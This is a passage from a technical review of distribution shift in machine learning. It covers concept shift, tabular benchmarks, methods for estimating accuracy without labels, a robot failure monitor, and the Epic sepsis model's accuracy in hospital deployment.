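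In image recognition, models that are more accurate on the source data are usually more accurate on the target data too. The relationship is nearly linear and is known as accuracy on the line. Liu and colleagues found that it weakens when concept shift is strong, so source accuracy is then a less reliable guide to choosing a model.

The coin example shows why. From source to target, the accuracy of copying X falls from 90% to 30%, that of a constant answer stays at 50%, and that of reversing X rises from 10% to 70%. Plotting target accuracy against source accuracy gives a straight line that slopes downwards, so the best model on source data is the worst on the target. Real shifts usually change the answers for only some inputs, so we would expect a weaker correlation more often than a negative one.

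*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) introduces a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, education, health care and voting, and reports a linear trend between source and target accuracy. This may be compatible with the previous result despite the apparent conflict. Some tasks are easier than others in both places, which produces an upward trend across tasks even if source accuracy is a poor guide to the best model for any one of them. The two studies also cover different mixes of shifts.

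TableShift also found that the loss of accuracy was strongly related to changes in label proportions. A single policy change, such as looser rules on food stamps, can cause both these changes and concept shift, so the finding does not make concept shift less important.

### Causal variables or all variables

If concept shift is common, using only variables that cause the label seems sensible. The probability of the label given its causes is the same everywhere, provided that all the causes are recorded and the mechanism that produces the label stays the same. Even then, the label's relationship to other variables, such as aspirin use in the lung cancer example, may change.

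Reddy and colleagues try to explain why this advice fails in practice. They start from a study of 16 prediction tasks by Nastl and Hardt (2024), which found that models using every available variable were more accurate than models restricted to causal ones, in both the source and the target.

Reddy and colleagues ran their own comparison on eight TableShift datasets, which cover food stamps, income, unemployment, public health insurance, hospital readmission, diabetes, hypertension and answers in an online learning system. They used three nested sets of variables. The first contains only variables that clearly cause the label, the second adds those that arguably do, and the third contains all the variables. XGBoost and the neural network use ordinary training (ERM). XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Group DRO minimises the error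 in the worst training group. IRM looks for a representation of the inputs for which the same classifier is best in every training environment, and VREX penalises differences in loss between environments. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Target, causal variables | Target, arguably causal | Target, all variables | Source, all variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 85.2 |
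| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 83.6 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 78.4 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 71.2 |
| VREX | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 59.7 |

Extra variables clearly help. With XGBoost, they raise target accuracy by 7 points and reduce the drop in accuracy from source to target from 11 points to 8. But nearly all of the gain comes from moving to the "arguably causal" set. Adding the remaining variables gains only 0.3 points for XGBoost and slightly lowers accuracy for three of the other four methods. The table is therefore weaker evidence for using effects of the label, or mere correlates, than it first appears. It may mostly show that the strictly causal set was too small.

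The loss in accuracy from source to target can also be misleading as a measure of robustness. VREX is more accurate in the target than in the source, but it is still 14 points less accurate than XGBoost in the target. TableShift reports a milder form of this, in which robust methods reduced the gap but also lowered source accuracy.

The invariance methods do badly partly because they fit the source badly. IRM is 12 points behind the neural network before any shift. These figures are averages over five randomly chosen settings of each method, which lowers the scores of methods that need careful tuning. In their slides for the final version of the paper (2026), Reddy and colleagues list a second set of averages without explaining the difference. In that set, the neural network scores 80.9% in the target, Group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. The ranking is the same, but the network's score drops only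 3 points from source to target, compared with 10 in the table.

### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute both the success of ordinary training and the value of non-causal variables to shifts in hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect the inputs as well as the label. Their argument uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let E be the environment a case comes from, φ the model's internal representation of the inputs, and Ŷ its prediction. Then

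I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)] + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)].

The left side measures how informative the predictions are. The first term on the right is the information the representation gives about the label when the environment is known. The next is the information missing from the prediction. The brackets contain four measures of shift: label shift minus concept shift, then the shift in the representation minus its shift within each label, which Reddy and colleagues call variation.

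Their main theorem is that the brackets cancel when a hidden variable affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X. A good model should then maximise the first term, which means learning relationships specific to each environment. Methods that force the same relationship on every environment would have the wrong objective. Prashant and colleagues' mixture of experts fits this advice because it has a separate expert for each hidden condition.

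The decomposition is correct, but the theorem is not. There are two ways to add up what the representation and the label together reveal about the environment:

I(φ; E) + I(Y; E | φ) = I(Y; E) + I(φ; E | Y).

This equation implies that variation minus feature shift always equals concept shift minus label shift. In the 2025 preprint, Reddy and colleagues assert that when X causes Y, variation is at least as large as feature shift and label shift is at least as large as concept shift. But the first claim implies that concept shift is at least as large as label shift, so both claims can hold only if concept shift equals label shift and variation equals feature shift. The case in which Y causes X has the same problem, and they kept both pairs of inequalities in the slides for the final version.

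They are not equal in general. In the earlier example with the biased coin, the switch affects both X and Y, and X affects Y, as the theorem requires. The label is 1 in 20% of cases in both source and target, so label shift is zero. But when X is 1, the chance that Y is 1 falls from 69% to 10%. If we pool the two environments in equal parts, concept shift is about 0.20 bits. A predictor that outputs X uses all the information in X, so by the theorem its output should carry 0.22 bits of information about the label, but the correct figure is 0.02 bits.

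The practical advice still holds without the theorem. In this example, giving the predictor the identity of its environment would add exactly those 0.20 bits. But how much environment-specific relationships matter then depends on the size of the concept shift, which has to be measured.

In a preprint, Reddy and colleagues estimated concept shift in eight datasets. Seven of the estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13 bits, which is impossible because a yes-or-no label contains at most 1 bit of information. The estimates barely varied between random subsets of the data, which suggests a systematic error. They used the software package NPEET, whose standard estimator compares distances between neighbouring data points. This method works for continuous quantities but may be unsuitable for yes-or-no labels and numbered states.

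Any three of the quantities in the equation above determine the fourth, which allows a rough check. For food stamps, the other three estimates imply a concept shift of 0.030 + 0.126 − 0.108 = 0.048 bits, whereas the preprint reports 2.118. Across the eight datasets, the implied values range from 0.02 to 0.42. These values are at least possible, though they may also be wrong because they come from the same estimator.

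Even perfect measurements of the shifts would not show that confounding caused them. Reddy and colleagues infer hidden confounding from the presence of all four kinds of shift, but two unrelated changes can produce the same pattern. If one state has older residents than another and happens to have stricter eligibility rules, the inputs, the labels and the relation between them all differ, even though no hidden variable affects both inputs and labels within either state. The samples of 40,000 are also large enough that even trivial differences are statistically significant.

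Ordinary training may do so well for other reasons. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) cites an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts leave intact the unreliable correlations it learns. XGBoost may also lead simply because trees fit tabular data well, since it leads on the source data too. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues) offers a theoretical reason why boosting succeeds under hidden confounding, but it builds on the same theorem.

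### When a non-causal variable helps

Zuo and Wang give a cleaner account of why a variable that does not cause the label can help, and of when it does harm. Their example has one recorded cause, C2, and one that nobody measures, C1:

Y = C1 + C2 + noise,  X = C1 − C2 + noise.

All the causes and noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Y might be the severity of an illness and X a laboratory measurement. X has no effect on Y, but it carries information about C1. Adding C2 to X gives C1 plus noise, and the best guess of C1 is half of that sum. The two candidate predictions are therefore C2 and C2 + (C2 + X)/2.

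Suppose somebody fits both before any shift occurs and leaves them unchanged. Their average squared errors are then as follows.

| Situation | C2 alone | C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C1 rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Extra noise in X, variance 16 | 2 | 5.5 |

The hidden change in the second row hurts the purely causal predictor most, because that predictor cannot detect that C1 has shifted. X shifts with C1, so using X corrects for half the difference. This advantage disappears when the link between X and C1 weakens, and once the extra variance exceeds 2, including the laboratory measurement makes predictions worse.

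Invariance methods do even worse here. When the mean of C1 varies between training environments, the relation between Y and every set of recorded variables varies too. A method that requires invariance must reject them all and predict the same number for everyone, with an error of 3 before the shift and 7 after it. Zuo and Wang observed such a collapse in real bicycle-sharing data.

Their own method chooses variables separately for each environment:

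1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of variables, using the pooled labelled data from all training environments.
2. In each training environment, record the error of every predictor, along with a summary of the inputs, such as their variances and correlations.
3. Train a selector that takes the summary and puts weights on the predictors, so as to make the average error small.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs. Use the predictor with the most weight, or a weighted average of them all.

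In the example, extra noise raises the variance of X and weakens its correlation with C2, while a change in the mean of C1 affects neither. Both statistics can be computed without labels, so the selector can learn to keep X in one case and drop it in the other. The selector doesn't need a causal diagram, but a user who knows that a variable is a cause can require every predictor to include it.

The method adapts only the choice of variables and keeps the coefficients fixed. Zuo and Wang also considered a more flexible version in which every coefficient varies with the environment. In their simulations, the restricted version did better when many variables needed no adaptation or when the test shifts went beyond those in training.

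Selectors of this kind fail on some shifts. If a laboratory recalibrates its equipment and every reading of X comes out 2 units too high, the inputs look exactly as they do when the mean of C1 rises by 2, so no summary of them can distinguish the two cases. After the recalibration, C2 alone has an error of 2, and adding X raises it to 2.5. An analyst who doesn't know which case is more likely might still keep X, because it increases the error by 0.5 after the recalibration but reduces it by 3.5 when the mean of C1 rises.

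The method also needs training environments in which the useful variable sometimes failed, because otherwise the selector has nothing to learn from. The formal guarantee assumes many environments, with new ones drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. Zuo and Wang report that the method predicted better than fixed choices of variables did in both of their real applications, but the gains on census income were small.

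### A few labels from the target

Zeng and colleagues instead assume that someone can collect a few labels from the target state, and they use a language model to supply general knowledge that the table lacks. Their method writes each row as text, such as "The age is 40", and the language model converts the text into 4,096 numbers. They train a small neural network on data from the source state to predict the label from those numbers. They then train the small network further on 32 labelled examples from the target state, without changing the language model.

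They tested this on 7,650 shifts, with 2,550 pairs of source and target for each of three census tasks. For each task, they measured how often their method was the best, counting only the pairs in which the best method beat the runner-up by more than 1 point.

| Task | Language-model numbers only | With further training on 32 target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
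| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

The middle column is not free of target labels either, because the researchers used 32 of them to choose the settings of each model.

Further training with labels for 32 people raised performance on the public health insurance task by 1.2 points on average and by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the worst shifts, a large gain from so few labels. The same labels were too few to confirm the improvement, because an accuracy of 80% measured on 32 cases has a standard error of about 7 points. Adding a description of each state's economy from Wikipedia raised performance on this task by another 1.4 points on average. With 64 labels, using half to train and half to choose settings worked better on two of the three tasks than using all of them to choose settings.

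These experiments date from 2024, and the language model and its competitors are now old. One competitor was an early version of TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Such models learn in advance from huge numbers of tables. They can then predict labels for new rows from the labelled source rows, without further training.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent tabular foundation models on three TableShift datasets, predicting loan repayment, voter turnout, and high lead levels in children's blood. Two of the models needed too much memory to run on the voting data. AUROC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, with the largest drops in the blood lead task, where the source data covered better-off children and the target data covered poor ones. Models that did better on the source data generally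 did better on the target data, which agrees with the TableShift trend. Pretraining on real tables did not make the losses smaller.

The smaller differences deserve little weight. Loza and colleagues write that every model did worse in the target on every dataset, but their breakdown by type of pretraining includes a few that did slightly better. The source test set for loan repayment has only 278 people, so AUROC measured on it has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Loza and colleagues describe the loan dataset as a case of label shift. Pure label shift cannot change AUROC for a fixed scoring rule, because the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Any real loss on that dataset must therefore have another cause.

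The study covers only three datasets, too few to show how often these models fail badly. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) covers 14, including census income and hospital readmission, with accuracy losses ranging from negligible to catastrophic. The paper's task is to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones without target labels.

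## Trials of methods that estimate accuracy without labels

Most operators of a deployed classifier have plenty of new inputs but few new labels. Some methods that work without labels only raise an alarm, and others estimate accuracy. None can work for every shift, because a classifier's accuracy can differ between two target distributions with identical inputs. Trials can show how well the methods work on the shifts researchers have collected.

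### Tests for changed inputs

The simplest approach checks whether the new inputs follow the same distribution as the old ones. Standard statistical tests lose power when each input consists of thousands of pixels. An early comparison by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, therefore tried several ways of first reducing each image to a few numbers. The best one worked as follows:

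1. Run the source and target images through the trained classifier and keep its output probabilities. With ten classes, that gives ten numbers per image.
2. For each of the ten, measure the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in source and target (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test).
3. Raise an alarm if any of the ten tests gives a p-value below 0.05/10 = 0.005. Dividing by ten keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

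Lipton and colleagues proposed testing the classifier's outputs to detect label shift, but the test also worked well on other kinds of simulated shift, such as added noise.

An alarm of this kind does not show that accuracy has fallen. In the coin example, noisier irrelevant digits would set off a test on the raw inputs without lowering accuracy. A test on the outputs would correctly not react to them, but would also fail to detect when the hidden switch moved.

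Rabanser and colleagues suggested labelling a few target inputs to find out whether a shift was harmful. They trained a second classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs, and proposed checking the original model on the inputs that this classifier most confidently identified as target. Because these are the most unusual inputs, accuracy on them can differ greatly from accuracy on the target as a whole.

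### Estimates from confidence

A classifier's average confidence estimates its accuracy if the confidence is calibrated. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so a common correction takes the accuracy measured on the source data and subtracts the drop in average confidence between source and target.

The threshold method of Garg and colleagues, average thresholded confidence, doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on held-back source data:

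1. Find the confidence level that exactly 80% of those source examples exceed, say 0.7.
2. Count the target examples whose confidence exceeds 0.7.
3. Report that share as the estimated accuracy. If 65% of target examples exceed the threshold, the estimate is 65%.

In the coin example, the confidence of every prediction stays at 90% when the switch moves, so the average does too. The threshold has to let through nine tenths of a set of identical values, so we have to break ties at random, and nine tenths of the target cases then pass as well. Both methods give an estimate of 90% when the true accuracy is 30%.

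The version with the biased coin is in some ways worse, because the methods' estimates do change. The model's confidence is 97% when X is 0 and 69% when X is 1, and X is 1 more often in the target, so average confidence falls from 90% to 80%. The threshold method gives 76%. Accuracy is again 30%, but an operator might take either estimate for a sensible correction.

### Agreement and extrapolation along a line

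Another kind of forecast uses accuracy on the line, a linear relationship between source and target accuracy that Miller and colleagues documented across many datasets in 2021. If two older models scored 80% and 90% on the source, and 60% and 75% on the target, the line through them rises 1.5 points for every point of source accuracy. A new model with 94% on the source should then get about 81% on the target. This extrapolation is mainly useful when the older models' scores are available but the labelled target data is not, since anyone with the labels can test the new model directly.

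Baek and colleagues removed the need for target labels in 2022. They found that when models' target accuracies plotted against their source accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree with each other also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Because agreement can be measured without labels, a forecaster can train several networks, plot each pair's agreement on the target against its agreement on the source, fit a line, and use it to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

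In the coin example, the agreement line differs from the accuracy line. Copying X and always answering 1 agree on half the cases in both source and target, while copying X and reversing X never agree in either. Because agreement is the same in both places, the agreement line predicts that copying will keep its 90% accuracy, but the actual accuracies lie on a line that slopes downwards.

### How the methods compare

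In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. Ranking models is easier than forecasting their accuracy, because a method that overestimates every model by 30 points can still rank them perfectly.

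Four methods did best overall. Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and the threshold method on 19. A third method, which matches the target predictions to the source's label proportions and applies a threshold to the cost of each match, was effective on 18. The fourth, neighbourhood invariance, measures how often a model gives the same answer to altered copies of an image. It was effective on 15 of the 27 datasets with results. The table gives rank correlations for some of the datasets.

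| Dataset and what changes | Agreement | Confidence threshold | Matching | Invariance | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial corruption) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 9 |
| NICO++ | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| FMoW (satellite images, time and region) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 4 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0 |
| TerraInc (wildlife cameras) | 0.42 | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0 |
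| CelebA (hair colour, tested on blond men) | 0.16 | 0.39 | −0.83 | 0.03 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays, worst patient group) | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.79 | 1 |

All ten methods failed on the two sets of wildlife pictures from new camera locations and on CelebA. In CelebA's training data, most blond people are women, so models learn to treat a male face as evidence against blond hair and misclassify blond men with high confidence. Yu and colleagues tested whether this correlation explains the failure by using each object category in a dataset of drawings and photographs as a separate target. The methods worked on these subgroups, which have no misleading correlation, so small subgroups alone don't explain the failure.

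The matching method's −0.83 on CelebA probably has another cause as well. Nearly everyone in the target is blond, so a good model should predict "blond" almost every time. Its predicted label proportions then differ from the source's label proportions, which the method treats as a sign of errors.

Almost all of these methods work on the NICO++ dataset, despite its large visible change. *NICO++* (2023) reports that the dataset has the largest covariate shift and the smallest concept shift of the nine compared, and Yu and colleagues suggest that this is why the methods work.

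Earlier papers often reported correlations above 0.95, but many of them compared only models with the same architecture and relied heavily on artificial corruptions, which are among the easiest shifts. Someone choosing between existing models for blurry photographs can use these methods with some confidence, but for a new patient group, these methods may rank the models in reverse order of accuracy.

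### An alarm based on disagreement

For many operators, it is enough to know when a single model has become unreliable. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M for this purpose. It looks for inputs on which other models that fit the source data well would disagree with the deployed one:

1. Train the classifier with a final layer that represents a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. Sampling from this range gives many slightly different classifiers.
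2. Draw a batch of held-back source inputs and measure how often each sampled classifier disagrees with the main one. Record the highest rate.
3. Repeat step 2 many times to see how the highest rate varies when nothing has changed.
4. In use, compute the highest rate for each batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is among the top 10% of the recorded rates.

On unchanged data, about 10% of batches set off a false alarm, and the operator can change this rate. D3M doesn't need the training data or any retraining while it runs, unlike Detectron, an earlier disagreement method. The table shows how often batches of 50 unlabelled inputs set off an alarm when accuracy had fallen.

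| Method | Heart disease, other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | Tumour slides, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on classifier outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Second classifier, source versus target | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The two tests for changed inputs hardly reacted to the new photographs, while both disagreement methods usually did. D3M's results on heart disease varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs.

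Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 got worse as the researchers added other age groups, and every method they tested detected this.

The formal guarantee applies to an idealised version of D3M with two possible labels. Its false-alarm rate is at most

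α + (1 − α) × O(exp(d − nε²)),

where α is the chosen rate, n the number of training examples, d a measure of how flexible the models are, and ε a safety margin on their error. With a margin of 5 points and d = 100, the exponential falls below 1 only above 40,000 examples. For large neural networks, d is usually so high that the formula guarantees nothing.

A "false alarm" here means an alarm when disagreement has not risen, which is different from an alarm when accuracy has not fallen. The two differ because disagreement may rise on inputs where the deployed model is right and the alternatives are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues try to connect them with a lemma, which assumes that the correct labelling rule stays the same and that disagreement rises by more than twice the distance between the two input distributions. But under their definition of distance, disagreement can never rise by more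 than the distance itself, so the second condition is never met.

Their theory also implies that the monitor would miss some harmful shifts, however large the batches. If the alternatives already disagree as much on source data as they ever do on the target, alarms are about as rare as false alarms. Disagreement depends only on the inputs, so in the coin example D3M would raise an alarm on 10% of batches both before and after the switch moves.

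Assumptions of this kind may be easier to defend for physical systems. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Test*, predict from operating conditions alone whether a system such as a power grid will stay stable often enough. Their test is valid if the distribution of the learned summary of those conditions does not change within the stable cases or within the unstable ones. This is the label shift assumption applied to the summary. When they deliberately violated this assumption, the test's decisions stayed correct as long as the violation was smaller than the safety margin.

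### When better source accuracy goes with worse target accuracy

The line predicts accuracy under a new shift only if that shift resembles the ones used to fit the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and camels by the sand. This shortcut improves accuracy where cows stand on grass and lowers it only in target data where they don't.

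Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift exposes such shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show the line, so they argue that these benchmarks don't test for harmful shortcuts. They recommend using data from before and after real events, such as a pandemic. However, benchmarks chosen because they break the line can't be used to estimate how often real shifts break it. In census data, for instance, the line weakens as concept shift grows but rarely reverses.

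A reversal can also be hidden inside a dataset whose overall trend is upward. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such cases:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the source and measure their source accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each target example correctly.
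3. Search for a subset of a chosen size in which the correlation between source and target accuracy is as negative as possible.

The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Target examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
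| Objects from four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Drawings and photographs | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole target and −0.60 in the subset. Both can be true if the models that are better overall do much better on a minority of examples and slightly worse on the rest. For example, a model that does 20 points better on 23% of cases and 3 points worse on the other 77% is about 2 points better overall.

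A search through so many subsets could produce a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers used one group of models to choose the examples and a separate group to measure the correlation. In a stricter test, the two groups came from different families of network, which changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion. Random subsets still showed a positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so the method was not simply picking the hardest cases. Subsets of different sizes, chosen independently, overlapped more than chance would explain. In the X-ray data, patients in the subset differed from the rest in sex, race and medical conditions.

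These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on quirks of particular models, but they don't show that shortcuts are the cause. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. A better model gives the true answer more often, which counts as an error when the recorded label is wrong, and this would happen with a new group of models too. A correlation also doesn't measure how steep the line is, so a very large subset could show this pattern even if all models do about equally well on most of its examples and the better models do worse on a smaller number.

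OODSelect needs target labels, so it can be used to audit a dataset but not to predict a failure. Choosing the target images that looked least like the source images did not find the same subsets, and accuracy on the chosen images often correlated positively with source accuracy.

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the line for a different reason. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained over 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. With correct labels, models that did better on the source also did better on the target. This relationship reversed when the researchers corrupted each label with a probability of one half and trained the models until they had memorised every label. It was weaker but still positive for models that had not fully memorised the labels, for example because training stopped early.

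To memorise a mislabelled image, a model has to rely on some detail that sets the image apart, such as a smudge. Relying on these details has little effect on source accuracy, but it causes errors when many of them change at once in the target data. More training data does not necessarily help, because it contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, larger training sets with noisy labels raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy.

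### Warning of a robot's failure before it happens

A monitor can learn from a robot's past failures which patterns in its internal activations tend to come before failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) released 3,180 annotated episodes of robots succeeding and failing, and trained a monitor called VLA-TuG on this kind of data. It warns about a single attempt, whereas the methods above estimate a model's average accuracy.

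At each step, a small network reads the activations of the model that controls the robot and updates a failure score. An alarm sounds when the score crosses a threshold. For failed attempts, the researchers trained the network only on the steps before the failure, because otherwise it might learn to recognise failures that had already happened, such as a bowl on the floor.

Each method's score was the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms would score about 20% at most.

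| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, unfamiliar tasks | Best other method, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 model | 75% | 48% | 40% |
| LIBERO, GR00T model | 71% | 47% | 51% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 68% | 40% | 42% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67% | 47% | 46% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 68% | 39% | 30% |
| Real robot | 48% | 26% | 25% |

VLA-TuG had the highest score in four of the six tests on unfamiliar tasks, but in two of those four it led by only about 1 point. On the real robot, its score for unfamiliar tasks was barely better than chance. A Gemini model labelled the failure times from the videos, so these scores also depend on the accuracy of those labels.

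The monitor trains in about 7 seconds on one graphics card and adds 0.12 milliseconds to each 54-millisecond call to the GR00T model. Annotation cost about one cent per failed episode and less than $50 in total.

Podolinsky and colleagues set the threshold to both limit false alarms and guarantee a minimum rate of early detection, with 90% confidence. They test many thresholds on separate episodes and keep only those that pass statistical tests for both requirements. If none passes, the procedure returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. When it did return one, both requirements were met in every run on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of these runs and the detection target in 57% to 90%. With competing calibration methods, the false-alarm limit held in at most 21% of runs on unfamiliar tasks.

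Even when both limits hold, how likely an alarm is to be right depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose the monitor catches 40% of failures and raises false alarms on 20% of successes. An alarm is then right 67% of the time if half of all attempts fail, but 18% of the time if a tenth fail. A shift can change the failure rate, and estimating the new rate requires outcomes from the new conditions.

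### What a few hundred labels provide

A random sample of 385 labelled target cases estimates accuracy to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The number comes from the usual formula for a margin of error,

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²,

where p is the true accuracy. The result is largest when p is 50%. At an accuracy of 90%, 139 labels would do. A margin of 1 point takes up to 9,604 labels. In the coin example, 385 labels would put the accuracy at about 30%, give or take 5 points, while the methods based on confidence and agreement still report 90%.

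The sample must be random and correctly labeled. If an annotator gets 5% of the labels wrong, the measured accuracy can be off by up to 5 points, however many labels the operator buys. At one cent each, 385 machine-made labels would cost about $4, but a cheap annotator may make mistakes on the same cases as the model it is checking.

A single sample describes only the period it comes from. An operator who labels 55 random cases a week collects 385 in seven weeks. If the coin's switch moves suddenly, average accuracy over the seven weeks is still 81% a week later, while accuracy on the latest 55 cases is about 30%, with a margin of error of 12 points. A short window therefore catches large drops quickly, but a longer one is needed to detect small drops.

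Repeated checking also makes false alarms more likely. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. Sequential tests avoid this by keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit. Nguyen and colleagues cite a method of this kind by Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), which needs the true labels either immediately or after a delay. They also cite one by Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), which uses labels requested from experts from time to time.

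An operator can also use alarms based on unlabelled data to decide when to collect extra labels. Those extra cases should stay separate from the random sample, because they were chosen for looking unusual and would bias the estimate of overall accuracy. The random sampling also has to continue when there is no alarm, or the operator would miss a change like the coin's switch.

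## Failures recorded in deployed systems

Labels can be used to measure a model's accuracy only if they record what the model is meant to predict. In hospitals, labels often depend on what doctors did as well as on what was wrong with the patient.

### A sepsis model and the definition of sepsis

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient is at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients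 had sepsis.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had used different labels. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to that of federal agencies, and discarded scores from after a clinician had already acted. A patient's record is the same under either definition, so no one could have detected the discrepancy from the inputs. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

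*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study at the same university that tested only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. In that test, the model gave higher risk scores to only 53% of the patients who developed sepsis, which is close to guessing. It had apparently relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. An order for antibiotics, for example, predicts sepsis very well in old records, but a warning is of little use by the time the order appears.

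Results also differed greatly between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined studies with a total cohort of about 920,000 and found an average AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports individual results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

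Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The original model's AUROC in the same four systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

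| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score above which it catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The last row counts patients who became septic within the first hour, before they had a blood count. They were excluded because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. In Michigan, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all cases. The second row shows that a threshold chosen in one hospital can be badly wrong for another. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

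### How a model's use changes its labels

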